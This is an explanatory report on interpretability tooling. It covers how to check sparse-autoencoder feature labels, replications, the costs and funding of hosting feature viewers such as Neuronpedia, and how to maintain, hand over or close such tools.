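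It is hard to write a program that decides whether a text is about an idea as loose as "tourist attractions", so "Scaling Monosemanticity" used Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match with the feature's label. Strong activations matched the labels very well, and weaker ones matched less well.

Robert AIZI's *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) uses the same chart to examine the Golden Gate feature's weaker activations. By Anthropic's ratings, text at the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. Only activations well above the median fit the feature's name, and AIZI estimates by eye that they make up less than 10% of the total. A reader who replied to the post preferred to weight each activation by its size, as in the earlier example of the blog feature. Templeton and colleagues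 also put most weight on the strongest activations.

Both sides can be right, because people use the feature's name for different purposes. Someone who wants to steer Claude towards the bridge needs only the strong activations. Weak activations also matter in AIZI's example of a system that shuts down an AI whenever a "code error" feature is active. They would constantly trigger shutdowns on correct code, and a higher threshold would let real errors through. AIZI suggests an easy improvement to the browser, printing each group's share of all activations next to its examples.

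Nobody outside Anthropic could check how often the Golden Gate Bridge feature fails to activate on text about the bridge. AIZI proposed searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on that phrase. Templeton and colleagues had only confirmed that the feature responds strongly to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and they left a proper measurement to later work.

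AIZI also asked whether a larger SAE finds the same features as a smaller one. Of 22 safety-related features that Anthropic listed for the smallest SAE, 7 had a related entry in the list for the largest, such as one for planning terrorist attacks and one for bomb-making. AIZI took this as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. Another reader replied that the lists were probably incomplete and gave 80% odds that a search of the full set would find at least some of the missing features, but that search needed Anthropic's help. The count of 7 is therefore a minimum, and it depends as much on how Anthropic compiled its lists as on the SAEs.

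Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. A reader who searches for a concept and finds no feature shouldn't conclude that the model lacks the concept.

The study of a code-error feature in "Scaling Monosemanticity" is a good model for seeking counterexamples, because each test ruled out an explanation that earlier examples had left open. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. It was active on typo-free code that divides by zero, so it didn't respond only to typos in code. The paper still doesn't claim that the feature covers every kind of code error.

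### Replications and extensions

Outsiders who can't rerun an analysis can repeat it on a different model. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described training an SAE on an open one-layer model. Nanda confirmed the main result that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. But more than half of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. The same direction appeared when Nanda trained with other random seeds, and Nanda couldn't work out what it meant. A replication that used Anthropic's own dictionaries might never have revealed this problem. Nanda released two of the SAEs with a tutorial so that others could study the problem too.

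Lin and colleagues describe MechInterp-Replication, a recent program by Zach Goldfine meant to make replication routine. It lets an AI coding agent repeat a paper's experiments on other models and submit the results for review. Goldfine has used it on six open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. An agent can also repeat a paper's mistakes, so someone still needs to choose new counterexamples.

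**Mouse visual cortex.** *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) described artificial neurons that respond to borders between fine detail and smoother areas. OpenAI credits Microscope with helping to discover them. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in living mice, which they reported in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They used this "digital twin" to make 20 images for each neuron. The images were as different from each other as possible, but each was predicted to produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. The next day, the researchers showed the images to the same mice. The real responses averaged 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the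 prediction.

Many of the neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. One area responded to any piece of a certain texture, while the other required a fixed pattern. In about three-quarters of the neurons, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. When the researchers replaced objects and backgrounds in photographs with artificial stripes, 99.1% of the neurons preferred images that contained a boundary, and 39.2% preferred a boundary marked only by a difference in fineness. They ran this experiment only in the digital twin, so its results are less certain than those from live mice.

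The study makes it more plausible that detectors like those in the 2021 article are useful for seeing in general and aren't an accident of one network. It doesn't test whether the neurons in the vision models do what the article describes. The match is also loose, because the mouse neurons tolerate shifts in the fine texture but require a particular coarse pattern. Ding and colleagues used their own recordings and model, not a released browser. At most, the earlier tools helped researchers notice this kind of detector.

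**Circuit-Motifs**, a tool by Michael J. Kenney, depends directly on released data. It loads any attribution graph in Neuronpedia's format and uses a method from systems biology to look for network motifs, which are small patterns of connections that occur more often than expected by chance. In a feed-forward loop, for example, A influences C both directly and through B. The Dallas graph contains one, since "Dallas" influences "Austin" directly and through "Texas".

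Neuronpedia contributed the common file format, which lets an outsider's program read everybody's graphs. The April 2026 announcement presents the method without findings, so it neither supports nor weakens earlier claims about circuits. Users need to choose the comparison carefully, because influence in an attribution graph runs only from earlier layers and tokens to later ones. A random graph with arrows in every direction would make ordinary patterns look special. Pruning also changes the counts, so a motif that appears at one threshold but not at the next probably reflects the pruning more than the model.

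### What a release can leave out

All these checks assume that the tool shows a fair selection of what the researchers found. In June 2024, OpenAI announced an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features, along with a viewer. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, Willison quotes a note on the viewer saying that only 65,536 features are available, about 0.4% of the total, with no reason given. A button opens a random feature, and the most interesting one Willison found, number 5140, seems to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. A reader can't tell from the note whether such odd mixtures are as common in the other 99.6%.

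Suppose that a reader finds 80% of the features in a viewer clear. The share in the full dictionary then depends on what the publisher left out:

| Share of the dictionary missing from the viewer | Possible share of clear features in the full dictionary |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 77–81% |
| 30% | 56–86% |
| 99.6% | Under 1% to over 99% |

The last range is much narrower if the publisher chose the features at random, which is a good reason for the publisher to state how it chose them.

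The first two rows use the shares of features that Goodfire removed from its SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Those shares include dead features, so readers can't tell how many live ones are missing. The harmful content was mostly graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAEs had learned from their chat training data. Goodfire didn't think that releasing SAEs for these models would meaningfully add to risks such as biological weapons. Safety researchers could ask for the unmoderated versions by email.

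Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic explain that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons, so they leave out its size and the units on some charts, and use a simplified tokenizer. They also don't link to the examples for one feature, related to drugs, theft, slurs and abuse, because the texts are unpleasant.

Both companies took their examples from public text instead of their own training data. OpenAI's viewer uses a version of the Pile without several collections of books and subtitles, so a feature for film dialogue may have few good examples there. Anthropic used the Pile without one of its book collections, and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Templeton and colleagues warn that this text contains none of the conversations used to fine-tune Claude, and that features for such conversations may not show up clearly. A page in either tool may therefore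 be confusing because the right examples are missing. With an open-weight model, readers can supply their own examples, as Huang and colleagues did when they audited the labels for GPT-2 XL.

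## Choosing a host and paying for it

Where the publisher hosts the tool and how long someone pays for it determine how many of these checks readers can run. The main options are static files next to the paper, a shared platform such as Neuronpedia, and a service the authors run themselves. The table compares them for a release with one SAE for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and 16,384 features per SAE. The costs in the last row come from the budget below.

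| | Static files | Shared platform | Authors' own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The authors' lab or university | The platform's funders | The authors, from a grant or a company budget |
| What readers can do | Look up saved results | Look up saved results, and also test new text and steer if the platform runs the model | Whatever the authors build |
| What probably fails first | The links | The platform staff's time | The GPU server |
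| Authors' cost in the first year | $6,700 | $3,500 | $71,000 |

A recorded tool can run on static files, which the web server only has to send to the reader's browser. Even a search by label can work this way, because the labels for one layer, at about 50 characters each, come to less than 1 MB, which the browser can download and search by itself. Static files need hardly any maintenance because there is no model or database to crash. The main danger is that they go offline through neglect, for example when a lab reorganises its website or someone closes an old cloud account.

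A shared platform saves the authors most of the work. In early 2024, Lin set out Neuronpedia's aims and costs in a grant request on the funding site Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Lin wanted the site to give all interpretability researchers free hosting, so authors compete for the staff's attention instead of paying. In March 2025, Lin wrote that collaborations didn't scale well because they took up engineers' time, as well as time to talk to the researchers and check the results. Ordinary SAEs fit the site's existing pages, but a new kind of unit needs new ones, as OpenAI's weight-sparse model did, and the researchers may have to wait or write some of the code.

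Authors who run their own service can build any interface they like, but they have to keep a machine with a GPU running, and it will probably be the first thing to fail. Suppose each request takes five seconds and the server handles one at a time, so it can answer 720 an hour. If 1,000 people visit in the first hour after the announcement and send three requests each, the backlog at the end of that hour will take more than three hours to clear. Handling several requests at once shortens the queue, but one GPU still has a limit. A few months later, the team may be paying for a GPU that is idle nearly all day.

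### A worked budget

Hosting costs consist of one-time computation, storage, data transfer, machines that run continuously, and staff. Neuronpedia's own figures give an estimate for storage. In March 2025 it had more than 4 TB of data for more than 60 million features, or roughly 67 KB per feature. This included more than 3 billion activation records, about 50 per feature. At 67 KB each, the 425,984 features in this example need about 28 GB, which fits on an inexpensive USB drive.

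The table estimates the cost of the authors' own service. All the prices are round-number assumptions, not a provider's list prices, so a team should replace them with current quotes. The estimate also assumes that the SAEs already exist.

| Item | Assumptions | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the feature pages | 4 GPU-hours per layer, at $1 an hour | $104 | $0 |
| Labels | One per feature without a score, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens | $474 | $0 |
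| Storage | 28 GB, at $0.025 per GB per month | $9 | $9 |
| Data transfer | 10,000 visits a month with 20 feature pages each, and 100 full downloads a year, at $0.10 per GB | $300 | $300 |
| Server for the website and database | $100 a month | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| GPU kept running | One with 24 GB of memory, at $1 an hour | $8,760 | $8,760 |
| Staff | An engineer who costs $150,000 a year, for three months to build the tool and one day a week afterwards | $60,000 | $30,000 |
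| Total | | $70,847 | $40,269 |

Staff time accounts for 85% of the cost in the first year and 75% in each later year. Storage is almost free, and its price would have to rise a thousandfold before it cost as much as the GPU. The 10,000 ordinary visits a month account for only $16 of the data transfer cost, and the 100 full downloads account for the rest.

The estimate depends most on the engineer's assumed pay. In a funding request on Manifund, Lin budgeted $90,000 for taxes and $5,000–7,000 a month for living costs in California, or $150,000–174,000 a year. Some people do similar work for much less. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported AI safety work, for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff to build and maintain websites for the AI safety community. It included $66,000 for stipends,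 or about $53,000 per full-time person. At that rate, the staff in the table would cost about $21,000 in the first year and $10,600 in each later year, still more than the GPU.

With a large model, the GPUs become a bigger expense than the engineer's time. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so it needs at least two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. If each GPU costs $3 an hour, the pair costs $52,560 a year. From the second year on, that is well above the $30,000 a year for an engineer working one day a week.

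With 200 requests a day at five seconds each, a GPU works for about 17 minutes and is idle for almost 99% of the day. Renting it only while it works would reduce the $8,760 to about $100 a year, plus the charge for startup time. But a reader who arrives when the GPU is off has to wait for the model to load, and may well leave first.

The other two options are costed on the same assumptions. A team that publishes static files needs neither the GPU nor the database server. If two weeks are enough to make the pages with an existing library, the engineer's time costs $5,800 and everything else about $900. A shared platform requires an estimated one week of the engineer's time to prepare and check the data, at $2,900, plus up to $600 for computation if the authors do it themselves.

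A team that wants its own service can also start from Neuronpedia's open-source software. If this cuts the building work from three months to one, it saves $20,000 in the first year. But when the software came out in March 2025, Lin said the biggest risk for people reusing it was poor documentation and structure.

Neuronpedia doesn't seem to have published a hosting bill to check this budget against. The closest figure is in Lin's 2024 request, which estimated $3,000–5,000 a month for servers and databases when the site ran GPT-2 Small without GPUs. That is $36,000–60,000 a year, about four to six times the cost of the two machines in the table, so the table's figures are probably low for a team that expects heavy traffic. Very little of Lin's estimate can have been for storage, because the roughly 295,000 feature pages the site had recently added take up only 20 GB at 67 KB each.

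### Neuronpedia's funding

Lin is a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup. In 2023 Lin built a working version of Neuronpedia, which was a game at the time, before asking for money. Austin Chen of Manifund then gave $2,500 as a reward for the finished work. Chen wrote that three to four weeks of engineering at that quality would cost $10,000–20,000 at market rates. Lin also received $25,000 from "EV", which probably means Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several effective altruism projects.

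By 9 February 2024 this money was gone, and Lin was paying for the site personally while working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, operations and fundraising. Lin asked Manifund for $250,000 for a year, which Lin described as close to the minimum for keeping the site running. Between 76% and 86% of it was to pay people, including taxes. Lin thought $500,000 would be ideal, since it would pay for contractors to build several things at once. Lin also wrote in the request that the site hosted such a small model because GPT-2 XL would have required a GPU with a fair amount of memory.

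The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for a year of work, during which Lin was full-time on the site and Joseph Bloom helped set its direction. The fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024 doesn't give the amount, but it shows that the fund paid a total of $5.36 million to 141 grantees, an average of about $38,000 each. A grant for all of Lin's $250,000 would have been almost 5% of that total.

In the same report, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the fund would be stricter with applications for mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a model's internal workings. They reasoned that other funders and employers now supported this work, partly because of advances by the fund's own grantees. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the organisation has since replaced the fund with a new one, the Transformative AI Fund.

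Neuronpedia became part of Decode Research, a group that also maintains SAELens, a software library for SAEs. In Manifund's *decode research compute for generating dashboards*, Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges asked for a grant to make 40 million labeled feature pages for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. They had already made about 20% of the pages and planned to spend all of the grant on computation.

The balance of costs changes at the scale of this request. One-time computation costs under $600 in the budget above. For 40 million features, the labels alone would cost about $6,500 at the lowest prices considered earlier, and about $44,500 at the prices in this budget. The pages would take up 2.7 TB, which would still cost only about $67 a month to store at the assumed price. A publisher with a collection this large should raise the money for computation before it starts, as Decode Research did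 for most of the pages.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the largest grant with a public amount, $133,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn for the general support of Decode Research. The $20,000 in brackets next to it is probably an advance that counts towards the total, since the fund's complete list also gives $133,000. The grant is about half of what Lin, then the only full-time worker, had considered close to the minimum for a year.

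General support is useful to a site like Neuronpedia because it can pay for repairs and salaries, while the Gemma Scope grant could pay only for new pages. But a site may not receive general support every year. Decode Research isn't in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published lists for 2025 or 2026, though it may not have applied, or it may have had enough money from elsewhere.

The 2024 grant went to Ashgro Inc., a fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives donations for projects and handles their accounts). Decode also takes public donations through Ashgro. This arrangement could suit a research team that wants to accept grants for a tool without founding its own charity.

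By autumn 2026, Neuronpedia had more than 5 TB of data and listed 35 releases and 40 models, up from 11 models in March 2025. Its named supporters are Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. The number of models grew much faster than the amount of data, probably because many of the new models have only a live tool, such as the Jacobian lens, and few saved pages. If so, more of the site's costs now come from running GPUs, and faster software, such as the engine Lin released in August 2026, matters more than cheaper storage.

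### The case for one shared platform

Teams can save a lot of money by sharing a GPU. Ten teams that run their own services need ten GPUs, each idle most of the time. If all ten releases use the same model and get 200 requests a day each, one GPU can process a day's requests in less than three hours. At the assumed price, the teams together would pay $8,760 a year instead of $87,600. The saving is smaller if the releases use different models, since each model has to stay in memory or take time to load.

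Teams on a shared host also share the engineering. When Neuronpedia added AxBench, a Stanford benchmark of steering methods, it built pages for exploring and searching "concepts", an alternative to SAE features. Later releases could use the same pages. A team with its own site would have to pay to build them again, and staff time is the largest item in its budget.

When pages share one format, readers need to learn the interface only once. They can open a feature from Google DeepMind next to one from a PhD student and find the same kind of histogram and the same controls for testing new text. But the common layout can make two pages look more comparable than they are, because the texts, the context length and the labelling model may all differ. A platform can reduce this problem by printing these settings at the top of every page.

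The most serious objection to sharing a host is that so many tools depend on one site. Suppose that any host has a 10% chance of closing in a given year. If each of Neuronpedia's 35 releases had its own host, three or four would disappear in an average year. On one platform, the average loss would be the same, but it would come from a 10% chance each year of losing all 35 at once. A platform with paid staff probably closes less often than a server that a student set up for one paper, which favours sharing. But losing all the tools at once would do more harm than losing the same number over a decade, because readers would have nothing similar to use.

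The site's small staff makes this risk more concrete. In early 2024, the site depended on one person working 70 hours a week without pay. The Gemma Scope grant request named three people, and the same few names appear on most of the site's 2026 announcements. If one of them left, some of the 40 models might well go without repairs for months, even with enough money for the servers.

Neuronpedia also depends on the companies whose research it presents. Of its nine most prominently featured releases, five come from Anthropic or its Fellows program and two from Google DeepMind. Anthropic also helps fund the site. These relationships bring readers important tools that they might not get otherwise. They could also make a small team reluctant to publish something that embarrasses a partner, although there is no sign that this has happened.

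The Gemma Scope request is a mild example of how a partner can influence what a platform makes public. Lin first left out details in case Google DeepMind didn't want them known, and added them only because someone outside the partnership asked. Austin Chen commented on Manifund that the request was a bit sparse and asked for more transparency, and Lin quickly agreed that there was no reason for secrecy because the project was already public.

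The live tools also depend on companies to release model weights, because Neuronpedia can run only open-weight models. If Google and Alibaba stopped releasing weights, the site could keep running its old models, but its readers would learn less and less about current ones. Hosting the tools separately, such as on a university's server, wouldn't help, because that server would need the weights too.

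For most teams, the savings are large enough to make a shared platform the best choice for a live tool. Running a separate service makes sense mainly when the interface is new or when only the team can run the model. A team that uses Neuronpedia can partly address the objection about relying on a single site by storing its own copy of the data, which costs about $9 a year. For about $6,000 more in staff time, it can turn that copy into static pages next to the paper.

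## Maintaining, handing over and closing a tool

Even a well-funded tool can stop working when the software it depends on changes, its maintainer takes a new job, or the company behind it turns to another product.

The table compares seven tools as of December 2026. For five of them it isn't clear whether the original site still works, so the last column assumes that it doesn't.

| Tool | State of the original | What readers of the paper can still check |
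|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's public chat with a steered model | Apparently offline about a day after its release | The text and the saved feature pages |
| Goodfire's SAE demo and API | Withdrawn by February 2026 | Pages, live tests and weights for the Llama 3.3 70B SAE |
| OpenAI Microscope | Unclear | The models' weights, and newly made pages for InceptionV1 |
| OpenAI's viewer for GPT-2 XL's neurons | Unclear | The model's weights, and the data for as long as OpenAI stores it |
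| OpenAI's viewer for GPT-2 Small's features | Unclear | Pages on Neuronpedia, and the weights of the model and SAEs |
| OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4's features | Unclear | Only the text |
| Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's site of neuron pages | Unclear | Copies of some of its data, and the weights of public models such as GPT-2 |

### Old software and absent maintainers

OpenAI's announcement of Microscope is still online and links to the tool. In it, OpenAI promised more models "in the coming months", but the page has no later note about whether the tool is still running. OpenAI made Microscope's pictures with lucid, so readers could in principle recreate them. TensorFlow's *lucid* (2018) is still available under an open licence, but its owners have archived the code, so it is now read-only. The last update was in February 2023, and 85 issues were still open. Lucid's example notebooks relied on version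 1 of Google's TensorFlow library. Google's notebook service, Colab, later dropped that version, and a volunteer had to adapt the code.

Most readers would now do better with *Lucent*, a version of lucid for PyTorch, another machine-learning library. Its developers, who have no connection to lucid's, describe it as "pre-alpha", but it is good enough for research. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used it, with small changes to Lucent's copy of InceptionV1, to visualize SAE features, which Microscope never covered. A reader who checks an old claim with Lucent should first confirm that the converted model gives the same activations as the original on a few images, because a mistake in the conversion could make a correct claim about neuron 4c:447 look false.

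In 2026, Akanksha Devkar published a new microscope for InceptionV1 that covers 5,804 neurons. A typical page, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows a synthetic image, the ten photographs that most activate the neuron, and a crop of the part of each photograph that mattered most. The site consists of static pages, and readers can download the whole dataset, which has about 63,800 rows, consistent with one synthetic image and ten photographs per neuron. But it covers only one of Microscope's models. The neuron IDs, such as "conv2d0_0000", give the layer and channel but not the version of InceptionV1, so a reader still has to find out whether a number from an old paper refers to the same neuron.

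Some of the early papers didn't depend on Microscope. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) linked the car neuron and the window neuron to static "weight explorer" pages in Google's cloud storage. If those pages still load, they are more useful than Microscope's pictures for checking the claim about the car neuron, because that claim is about connections. But they will stay online only as long as someone keeps the storage account open.

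Even a small tool like the library sae_vis requires a lot of routine work. Six of the 18 entries in its published version history deal with dependencies or compatibility with other libraries. One removes a circular dependency, in which sae_vis and SAELens each required the other. McDougall has since stopped actively maintaining sae_vis to focus on a job, but still accepts other people's changes. A note at the top of the package's page explains this and points users to SAELens. SAELens uses a fork of sae_vis (a copy that other people develop separately) and has many more tools for working with SAEs.

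This is a good handover. In one paragraph, users learn that the old library still exists, why its author has stepped back, and where development continues. The handover also mattered to people who hadn't installed the library, since *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes the site's feature pages as using sae_vis. Existing pages don't need further updates to the library, but pages for a new model might.

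A tool still needs maintenance after it is handed to an active project, because that project changes too. Neuronpedia announced that SAELens had reached version 6, and the SAELens developers published a guide for moving older code to the new version. The same developers also run Neuronpedia, so the page-making library and the largest site for such pages now depend on one small group.

OpenAI's SAE code for GPT-2 Small had the opposite problem, with software requirements that were too strict for some users. The GitHub account hijohnnylin, which also hosts Neuronpedia's code, published a copy, *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, "specifically to remove version requirements". Strict requirements help people reproduce the original numbers, but they can stop others from installing the code alongside newer software. A publisher can serve both groups by keeping the package's requirements loose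 and providing a separate file with the exact versions used for the paper.

### Live services that closed

Golden Gate Claude may have been available for the shortest time of any tool in the table. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature strengthened. In May 2024, Willison wrote that the model seemed to have become unavailable about 24 hours after its release. Outsiders cannot rebuild it because they do not have Claude's weights. Readers can still study the examples that Anthropic chose for the paper, but they will probably never learn how the model would have answered questions that nobody asked while it was available.

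Goodfire's service lasted longer. In February 2026, the company added a notice to its article on Llama 3.3 70B saying that its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Goodfire gives no reason. It now promotes Silico, a platform for building AI models, on its website, so its priorities may have changed. Below the notice, the article still contains invitations to browse the feature map, use the API and experiment in the playground.

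Readers can still do much of this elsewhere, because Goodfire had published the SAE. Neuronpedia hosts its feature pages and labels, and runs the model so people can test new text or steer it. Programmers can send up to four prompts of 256 tokens each in one request. A reader could therefore repeat the test in which Llama talks like a pirate, but would have to choose the features and their strengths by hand. Goodfire's API had a function called AutoSteer that chose them from a description of the desired behaviour. Neuronpedia may also scale the strengths differently, so a setting of 0.6 might not have the same effect on both sites.

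Goodfire's notice would be much more useful with one more sentence on where to find the SAE and where people can still run it. A reader could easily conclude from the current notice that the results can no longer be tested.

The article's text still reports what happened at each steering strength, so even a reader without a GPU can see part of the evidence. Publishers can save far more for little money. Suppose a team picks 20 features and 50 prompts and runs each combination at six strengths, including zero, for a total of 6,000 answers. At five seconds per answer, this takes 8.3 hours and costs about $50 for a large model on two GPUs at $3 an hour each. At 2 KB per answer, the text comes to 12 MB. Readers couldn't add their own prompts, but they could see how often steering fails, as well as the few answers included in the paper.

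### OpenAI's language-model viewers and Neuroscope

The labels and activations for GPT-2 XL's neurons are in a storage account that OpenAI rents from Microsoft Azure, along with OpenAI's interactive paper on the labels. If OpenAI closed the account, readers could lose the paper and the data together. The viewer's code is public, but it would need a new source of data. GPT-2 XL is public too, so researchers could compute the activations again. That wouldn't recover the original labels, and GPT-4 might write different ones if it were run again.

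Recomputed activations won't match the published ones exactly. SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, a summary of the code repository, notes a bug in how OpenAI computed GELU, the function that GPT-2 applies to a neuron's input to get its activation. The differences are minor, but a reader who doesn't know about the bug could spend a long time looking for an error in their own code. The summary also warns that OpenAI used different methods for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, which makes their results hard to compare. At the time of the summary, the repository hadn't changed for about a year. Neuronpedia's *automated-interpretability* is an updated version of the code, though its page on the Python Package Index doesn't describe the updates.

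OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 Small are in a much better position. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a release of code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and a viewer for these and the GPT-4 SAE. The repository, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, has an MIT licence, so anyone may copy and change its contents. Neuronpedia's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has copies of at least seven of the SAEs, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists releases from December 2023 and June 2024.

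A copied SAE is only useful if readers can tell where it fits into the model. Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* (2024) is a good example of what to record. It gives the location of the weights, the number of features (131,072), the number format, and the exact point in the model from which the SAE reads its activations. A programmer can use these details to load the same SAE without the viewer.

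However, copies don't always preserve the same access. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023) has pages for the older set, but for now they show only recorded results because the site doesn't run the model for that set. Readers who want to test new text have to ask the staff to enable this feature, or run the tests themselves if they can program.

None of this is possible for GPT-4, because OpenAI published only the partial viewer and not the SAE or the model. If the viewer goes offline, outsiders can't make new pages and will have only the text of the paper and any copies people saved. A publisher with a closed model should take the most care to preserve its recorded pages, because nobody else can replace them.

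Neuroscope had a page for each neuron in a range of language models, showing the texts that most activated it. It is no longer the usual place to look up a neuron, but other tools have reused its data. Neuronpedia built its first version in 2023 from Neuroscope's and OpenAI's data, and another research group copied the top examples for 25 models into its own tool. For GPT-2 Small, readers can also use the neuron pages that Neuronpedia added in November 2026. Their top examples may come from different texts, so they won't necessarily include the ones an older paper discusses. Authors who cite a neuron page should copy the examples they rely on into an appendix.

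### How Neuronpedia prepared

In early 2025, Neuronpedia stopped most major changes to the site for about two months so that its staff could restructure, clean up and document the code, which it released on 31 March. Lin said the pause put long-term benefits ahead of new functions, and hoped that outside researchers would write some of the code for their own collaborations. The release also meets many of the requirements of a plan for closing the site, though Lin didn't present it as one.

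The code has an MIT licence, so another group could run the site without asking permission. Its parts work separately, so someone could, for example, keep the web pages and replace the model server. The staff also put all the public data into an open store on Amazon's cloud service. In March 2025 this included more than 50 million labels as well as the activation records. Researchers who run their own copy of the site can import any part of this data, and can export their own data in the same format for others to use.

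The release also left the staff less free to change the database. Its structure had been changing significantly from week to week, which was harmless while only one site used it. Lin promised more caution and better documentation, since a careless change could now break other people's copies.

Neuronpedia controls the store, so the store could disappear along with the site, and the data would be lost unless someone else had already copied it. At the prices assumed in the budget above, keeping a copy of 5 TB would cost $125 a month, which a university could easily afford. However, each full download would cost Neuronpedia about $500. If 20 groups copied everything in the site's last month, Neuronpedia would owe about $10,000 when it might have no money left. It would be safer to give one or two other institutions a full copy now.

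By April 2026 other GitHub users had forked Neuronpedia's code 98 times. This shows interest, but the forks don't include the data, and many are probably inactive. Running a complete copy was still a lot of work. According to Neuronpedia's installation guide at that time, two commands started the website on a user's own computer, but the user then had to import data into an empty database and set up a server for the model. A local copy could run only one model at a time, and the guide recommended at least 16 GB of memory. It listed ready-made settings for three combinations of model and SAE.

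Several parts of a copy of Neuronpedia would also have depended on other companies. Searching by label required an OpenAI API key, and the attribution graph server needed a Hugging Face account with permission to download Gemma 2 2B. If those companies changed their terms, the copy could lose these functions even if its own code stayed the same.

Adding a new SAE was harder still. The guide gave ten steps, marked "under construction". Users had to upload the SAE, add it to a list in SAELens, generate the pages with SAEDashboard (which took from half an hour to a few hours), and convert the files. They then had to email Neuronpedia and wait for its staff to upload the files to the shared store before importing them into their own copy. If the staff left, this step would stop working. A skilled programmer could probably load the files directly into the database, but the guide didn't explain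 how.

At the 2025 launch, Lin had also listed missing tests and page-making scripts that didn't retry after a failure. Neuronpedia's live tools have since moved to interp-engine. Anyone with an older copy would need to update it to use the same engine. Changing engines can alter results slightly, so a saved result should include the name and version of the software that produced it.

### A checklist for release and closure

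Most of the work belongs at the release. By the time a tool closes, the person who understands it may have left.

| At release | At closure | The failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable identifiers:** give every unit an address that names the model version, the dictionary and the unit's number | Redirect the old addresses, or publish a list that matches them to the new ones | Old papers cite InceptionV1 neurons by number, and several versions of the model exist |
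| **Exact versions:** record the model, SAE, texts and software, and keep a list of known errors | Save the final list next to the data | OpenAI's GELU bug causes small mismatches with the published GPT-2 activations |
| **Bulk data:** put the pages' data, and the weights if possible, in a store that another organisation controls | Check that the copy opens, and allow several months for downloads | The GPT-2 XL labels and the paper about them share one OpenAI storage account |
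| **A recorded copy of live results:** save the outputs for a fixed set of prompts and settings, including failures | Replace the live page with the saved results | Golden Gate Claude was gone in about a day, and outsiders can't rerun it |
| **A named maintainer:** give a contact, and make sure that a second person can reach the servers and accounts | Name a successor, as McDougall did for sae_vis, or state that there is none | Lucid's owners archived it with 85 issues open, and users had to find replacements themselves |
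| **A closing notice:** state how much warning users will get | Give the date, what has stopped, and where the pages, data and weights are now | Goodfire's notice doesn't mention that its SAE still runs on Neuronpedia |
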